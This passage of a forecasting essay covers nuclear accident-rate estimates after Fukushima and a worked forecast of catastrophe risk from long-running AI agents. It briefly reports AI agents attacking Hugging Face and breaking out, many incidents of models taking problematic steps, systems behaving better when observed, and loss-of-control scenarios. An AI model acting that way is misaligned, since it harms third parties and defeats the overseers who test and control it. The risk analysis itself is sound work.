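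Leaving them out entirely was also a mistake. The designers of each plant thought its core would not melt, and it is reasonable to judge a new estimate from designers against other reactors whose designers were confident. The critics' factor of ten partly served the same purpose in 1979, though it was based on arguments about the study's calculations and not on a count of earlier surprises.

### Estimates since Fukushima

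After 2011 statisticians had more accidents and about 14,500 reactor-years of data, but they still disagreed. In *How safe is nuclear power*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) divided four melts by 14,766 reactor-years to estimate a rate of one in 3,704, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. They concluded that the world could see more than one melt in the next decade. For 443 reactors over 25 years, the central estimate is three melts. Their rate of 2.7 per 10,000 reactor-years is very close to the 2.9 from the corrected analysis in 1980, but a different list of accidents would have given 5.2 or 6.7.

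Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how much a single accident should change the estimate. They fitted four models to the ten melts on Cochran's list, first with data up to 2010 and then with Fukushima added as one accident. The third column gives each model's probability of a melt somewhere in a fleet of 433 reactors in 2011.

| Model | Rate in 2010, per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance of a melt in 2011 | Rate after Fukushima, per 10,000 |
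|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 23% | 6.7 |
| Gamma prior of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years | 4.1 | 16% | 4.4 |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.32 |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 0.44 | 1.9% | 19.5 |

The first two models' estimates hardly change after the 2011 accident, because one more accident in 14,500 reactor-years is about what they predicted. They also treat a reactor from 1960 as exchangeable with one from 2010, which few engineers would accept. In the third model, the accident rate falls by about 11% a year. By 2010 its estimate was close to the plant models' figures, and it put the chance of the accident that happened the next year at about one in 240.

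The fourth model gives each past year 0.814 times the weight of the year after it. An accident ten years ago then counts for 13% of a new one, and by 2011 Chernobyl counted for less than 1%. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated this weight from the data. They could reject a weight of 1, which would have meant that accidents were independent and all years equally informative. But because the model discounts past years so quickly, it had very little evidence left by 2010, and one accident multiplied its estimated rate by 44. (Their summary describes the increase as tenfold, which doesn't match their table.) At the new rate, the world's reactors would have had a melt in about four years out of every seven.

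They defended a large jump in the estimate by arguing that Fukushima had revealed a general problem. People had known since the 1980s that waves over ten metres high had struck that coast, but neither the operator nor the regulator, which was too close to the industry, had acted on it. Other countries may also have weak regulators and plants in dangerous places. This is a good argument for raising the estimate for such plants, but a weaker one for multiplying the rate for every reactor in the world by 44.

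Their results also depend on the definition of an accident. In the working paper, the yearly weight falls from 0.814 to 0.684 when they use Sovacool's longer list instead of core melts, so the model discounts older data even faster. The published version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), compares three definitions and finds that the assumption of independence breaks down as the definition widens to include less serious accidents. That may be partly because the narrower definitions leave too little data to test the assumption well. Counting only Chernobyl and Fukushima, for example, leaves two events. Forecasts also vary widely with the definition. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the chance of an accident somewhere in the world within five years at 14% for the most severe level on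 the international scale, and at 67% for the top four levels.

Researchers also disagree about whether reactors have become safer. The falling rate in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's third model depends heavily on the early melts. Five of the ten had happened by 1969, when few reactors were running, and Rose and Sweeting count only one of those five. To get more data, Rose and Sweeting looked at lesser accidents. On the Guardian's list, the rate settled at about one per 1,000 reactor-years after the first 500 reactor-years. On Sovacool's list of 99, it fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. Sovacool's list includes 54 accidents in the US, but the rate elsewhere would have predicted about 15. Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or American reporting was better.

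Almost all these rates are higher than the plant models'. Lévêque considers possible reasons, including bad luck and missing accident sequences, and his best example is a wrong input. A Japanese research institute had estimated the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the Fukushima site at less than 2 in 100,000. But historians knew of six large earthquakes on that coast since the year 869, all apparently above magnitude 8, which is about one every 190 years. The institute had chosen too narrow a reference class by dividing the coast into areas so small that each had almost no earthquakes of its own, and it then trusted the nearly clean record that resulted.

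Someone deciding whether to build a reactor could use the whole range of accident-rate estimates instead of choosing one. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, took their best case from the manufacturer's target for a new European design, one large release of radiation in 10 million reactor-years, and their worst case from the historical record, one in 10,000. If an accident does €180 billion of damage, even the worst case adds only about €1.70 per megawatt-hour to a cost of several tens of euros. The thousandfold disagreement about the rate would then make little difference to the decision. But damage estimates vary too, and a German study that Lévêque cites goes as high as €5.6 trillion. With that much damage, the worst case would add about €45 per megawatt-hour, and the rate would matter a great deal.

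## A worked forecast for a new class of AI system

This example covers AI software agents that work for hours without a person checking each step. In December 2026 they are in much the same position as American reactors in February 1979, with a short record, no agreed catastrophe, and expert estimates that differ by large factors. Many of the forecast's inputs are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and rerun the arithmetic.

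### The event and the record

The forecast can use the threshold for catastrophe in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gives expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control, so an agent that crashed a power grid by mistake would probably not qualify.

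The forecast should include such mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts and successful forecasters, respondents most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes of a major AI disaster. The worked forecast therefore keeps the law's thresholds but drops its list of routes. The event is a single incident in which an action an agent takes without human approval materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in losses of any kind. This includes incidents in which criminals direct the agent.

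The outages of November 2026 are a hard test of whether the record is clean. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the American losses at more than $6 billion. CFi.CN's *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same analysis, gives about $7 billion for a worldwide Microsoft outage and $1.9 billion for a nationwide halt to American flights. Claims Journal's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost 'Billions of Dollars,' Duffy Says* (2026) quotes the US transportation secretary putting the cost of the halt at "billions of dollars". Both incidents pass the threshold for losses.

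Neither the Microsoft outage nor the US flight halt seems to meet the causal test. *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a software defect and officials blamed network problems for the flight halt. Both said they had no evidence that AI was responsible. But AI may have contributed indirectly. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank and National Security Agency sources told Congress that the month's outages followed updates rushed out to protect systems against AI hackers. The definition above requires an agent acting alone, and a person who installs a patch too quickly doesn't qualify, so the safety record stays clean.

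That ruling is provisional, because the institutions that failed have mostly investigated themselves. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) notes that the federal board that reviews serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. The forecaster assigns a 5% chance that a later inquiry will trace one of the outages to an agent.

### Exposure that keeps doubling

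The record starts in December 2024 and covers two years. Agents did far more work in the second year than in the first, and will probably do even more in the third.

Suppose exposure doubles every period, so the first four periods contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. These total 15, and the fifth period contains 16. From then on, each new period's exposure, t, almost equals all past exposure, T. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, t/(T + t), then gives about a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the next period. The Jeffreys prior, which has a shape parameter of 0.5, gives 1 − √(1/2), or about 29%.

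These figures never fall, so after ten clean doublings the forecaster would still put the chance for the next period at 50%. A positive prior exposure b gives a lower figure at first, but with a shape of 1 the chance is t/(b + T + t), which rises towards 50% as the clean record keeps doubling.

### Letting the rate rise

Agents have also changed. Developers release new versions every few months, each usually more capable, and users let agents do more without asking permission. Respondents in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected the longest software task that AI completes with 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours when surveyed to between three and four hours by the end of 2026. Systems may also behave better when they can tell someone is observing them, so clean test results should count for less than clean results from ordinary use.

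The hazard model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is a way to put such changes into the arithmetic. Its hazard, the rate of catastrophe per month, has three parts:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S).

State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given capability, and it builds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability increases, however long that takes, so pausing development stops the step hazard while the state hazard continues. Both hazards halve each time S, the stock of safety knowledge, increases by 0.69.

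The paper's main scenario shows that a clean record can mean little when the hazard rises steeply. It uses a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that 18 months of full-speed progress towards AI that outperforms top human experts would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. A quarter of the total hazard falls in the first 15 months and the rest in the last three. A world in this scenario would have a 71% chance of getting through the first 15 months safely, and if it did, it would face a 65% chance of catastrophe in the last three. The formula t/(T + t), counting months, would put the risk in those three months at about 17%.

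A forecast can account for a changing hazard by setting the rate at any time to λ × w, where λ is today's rate and w is the hazard at that time divided by today's. The chance of a clean record is then exp(−λ × weighted exposure), where weighted exposure is the sum of use × w over the period. The gamma formulas stay the same, with weighted exposure in place of T and t. If the hazard is rising, w is below 1 in the past and above 1 in the future, so the same weights make the past record count for less and raise the forecast risk.

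The worked forecast assumes four yearly changes:

| What changes each year | Effect on weighted exposure |
|---|---|
| Agents work twice as many hours | × 2 |
| Much of the new work repeats old work | × 0.7 |
| Agents become more capable and get wider permissions | × 1.6 |
| Safety research and monitoring improve | × 0.63 |
| **All four together** | **× 1.41** |

Weighted exposure therefore doubles every two years. All four factors are guesses, and the last is more cautious than the paper's fitted figure of about × 0.36. The two-year record is equivalent to 1.44 years of use at today's level, the next year to 1.20 and the next five years to 13.4.

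Changing versions weakens the record in another way, because the old versions' luck or quality may not carry over. A simple discount gives each version's exposure 80% of the weight of the next version's. With a new version every three months and steady use, two clean years then count as 1.04 years. However long the record runs, it can't count as more than 1.25 years. Unlike the weights above, this discount can't raise the forecast above the base rate.

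### Three reference classes

The candidate classes for AI have very different rates. This forecast uses three, with rates per year at today's level of use:

| Reference class | Rate | Weight | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical software | 0.3% | 30% | Published failure targets, raised because products have missed them |
| New hazardous technologies in their first decade | 3% | 50% | A guess that about one in four has a catastrophe within ten years |
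| Software and network failures costing over $1 billion | 10% | 20% | A guess that one happens each year and agents cause one in ten |

The weighted average of the classes' rates is 3.6% a year. The last class gets the least weight because the November outages prompted its inclusion, and classes chosen because of recent disasters tend to have rates that are too high. Each class has a gamma prior with a shape of 1, and the differences between classes add more spread.

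The clean record had a 99.6% chance under the software class, 96% under the new technologies and 87% under the billion-dollar failures. Bayes' rule therefore lowers the weight of the billion-dollar failures from 20% to 18%, and the average rate falls to 3.1%.

### Near misses

The clean record should be read alongside the near misses. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's chief executive called its agents' attack on Hugging Face the most severe. California has since sued OpenAI over that attack, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

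The forecaster scores the Hugging Face attack at 0.02, for a 1 in 50 chance that it could have gone on to cause the catastrophe defined above. Suppose there were 30,000 other incidents, each with a one in a million chance. The total is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 of a catastrophe, which the forecaster adds to the shape parameter of each prior. The count of 30,000 is probably too high, since some incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a test with nothing dangerous within reach should score zero. The one in a million chance could easily be too low.

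| Stage | Rate per year at today's use | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 3.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| After the clean record | 3.1% | 3.5% | 25% |
| After the near misses | 3.5% | 3.9% | 27% |

The near misses offset nearly all of the reassurance from two clean years. The five-year figure is about seven times the one-year figure because the table assumes that weighted exposure keeps growing by 41% a year. Few things grow at a constant rate for five years, so the one-year forecast is much more reliable.

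### Who should change their mind

The clean record lowered this forecaster's risk estimate by about an eighth. It should lower a more pessimistic forecaster's estimate by much more. The next table uses a prior with a shape of 1 and two clean calendar years, without adjusting for growth.

| Starting rate per year | Chance of two clean years | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 71% | 14% |
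| 5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.98% |

Someone who expected a catastrophe every two years should now expect one every four. Someone who started at 1% has learned almost nothing.

Many of the best-known disagreements about AI involve low yearly rates, so a short, clean record can't settle them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Spread evenly over 75 years, those are about 0.3% and 0.0016% a year. The chance of two clean years is 99.4% at the first rate and 99.997% at the second, so two clean years favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.006 to 1. Concerned participants who expect most of the danger to come later would have even less reason to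 change their forecasts.

### How much the forecast depends on its inputs

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Next year | Next five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 27% |
| Weighted exposure stays constant | 3.1% | 13% |
| Weighted exposure doubles every year | 4.7% | 50% |
| Shape of 0.1 in every class | 3.0% | 16% |
| Only half the record counts, because of new versions | 4.1% | 28% |
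| Without safety-critical software | 5.3% | 36% |
| Without new hazardous technologies | 4.3% | 25% |
| Without billion-dollar failures | 2.4% | 20% |
| Each minor incident scored at 1 in 100,000 | 6.0% | 38% |
| One November outage counted as a catastrophe | 13% | 64% |

The ruling on the outages matters most. Allowing for the 5% chance that an agent caused one of them raises the one-year forecast from 3.9% to 4.3%. For the five-year forecast, the growth assumption matters more than any choice about the prior other than the ruling on the outages. A forecaster could improve the growth assumption by collecting data on how much work agents do and what permissions they have. The discount for new versions hardly matters, because the record contained little evidence to discount.

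### How other forecasts treat the same record

Panels of experts already know that no catastrophe has happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 35% among the public. The experts thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035.

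Multiplying these answers gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, although this is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The implied rate is about 3% a year to 2031, 5% a year for the next four years and 4% after that. The worked forecast is higher, at 27% over five years, but its cost threshold is a hundred times lower. The experts' rate also rises before it levels off, whereas a gamma prior with constant exposure gives a rate that only falls while the record stays clean.

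A forecaster who takes the panel's 3% a year as a prior and then updates it on the clean record up to June counts the same evidence twice. Only the exposure and near misses since the survey, including the July attack on Hugging Face, are new evidence.

The panel's forecasts depend much more on expected AI progress than on past safety. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Two years without a catastrophe are too few to distinguish among risks this low, but forecasters can use data on how fast AI is improving to tell them apart.

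MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports far higher numbers from a survey of experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. According to MIT Sloan, the estimates cover the next five years, and a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. If they always happened together, it would be 10%. If the 85% figure were right, two years without a catastrophe would have had only a 47% chance, so such a record would be some evidence against that figure. But a forecaster would first have to decide whether democratic norms had collapsed, which accident logs don't record.

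Scenario models break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the chance of each. One version is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks because they need no history of catastrophes. That suits a new technology, but it also lets a modeller ignore the record. Entering the clean years as an observation would lower the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. If a network gives a 40% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of two clean years was only 36%, which is a reason to check the steps again. Jackson and colleagues also see test results and incidents as evidence that can update such networks, though experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated probabilities for every link.

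Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, worry about catastrophes that nobody has thought of. They borrow the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In one official exercise, they estimated their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta, given a specified street corner, wind speed and wind direction.

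Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. After a clean record, a baseline that uses only observed events has no events to estimate from, but their method can still use the imagined scenarios. They argue that detail can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague disaster may seem less likely once someone has to describe each step.

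The weakness of adding up scenarios is that each new one raises the total unless the underwriters revise the old ones. Fifty scenarios at 1% a year each, if they don't overlap, add up to a rate of 50% a year. At that rate, the chance of two clean years is only 37%, so the clean record is a useful check on the sum, though it would not show which scenarios the underwriters had overestimated.

A clean record is also a poor way to check compliance with a risk limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk from each leading company at 1% a month. If three companies were at the cap, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%, so a clean year would still be likely. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, or more than eight years for three companies, to show that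 the average rate was below the cap. That is one reason the proposal relies on outside assessors.

### A reporting template

When forecasters publish only a percentage, readers can't find the source of a disagreement. Jackson and colleagues list tracking assumptions among the open problems in AI risk modelling, and a short table is a first step towards solving it. The table template below is filled in for the worked forecast.

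| Item to report | Worked forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | One incident in which an agent's unapproved action contributes to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses |
| Borderline rulings | November 2026 outages excluded; 5% chance that this is wrong |
| Systems and dates | All developers' long-running agents, December 2024 to December 2026 |
| Unit of exposure | Years of use at today's level |
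| Exposure | 1.44 so far; 1.20 in the next year; 13.4 in the next five |
| Assumed growth | 41% a year, with its four factors |
| Reference classes | Rates of 0.3%, 3% and 10%; weights of 30%, 50% and 20% |
| Shape | 1 in each class |
| Near misses | 0.05 of a catastrophe, 0.02 of it from one attack |
| Forecast | 3.9% in one year; 27% in five |
| Lowest and highest in the sensitivity table | 2.4% to 13% in one year; 13% to 64% in five |
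| Next review | June 2027, or sooner after one of the events below |

The row for the event should also show whether misuse counts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A forecaster who leaves misuse out without saying so will appear to disagree with one who includes it.

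### When to revise

SB 53 requires large AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A forecast about agents needs a review more often than that, and some events should prompt one immediately:

- A catastrophe that meets the definition would raise the one-year forecast from 3.9% to 13%. An inquiry that traced an old incident to an agent would do the same.
- A near miss that luck alone stopped, scored at 0.1, would raise it to 4.6%.
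- An unusually large jump in capability, or permission for agents to run something like a power grid, would require a new growth factor and perhaps new weights for the classes. A pause would work in the other direction. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Mills, and in the hazard model that removes some step hazard while the pause lasts.
- Better reporting would change the near-miss count. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. The definition is narrow, however, and mostly covers incidents that injured somebody.

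Another clean year should also prompt a revision. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe or any new near miss, and weighted exposure grows as assumed, the estimated rate per unit of exposure will fall slightly. But because exposure will be higher, the chance of a catastrophe in 2028 will be 4.9%, a percentage point above the forecast for 2027.
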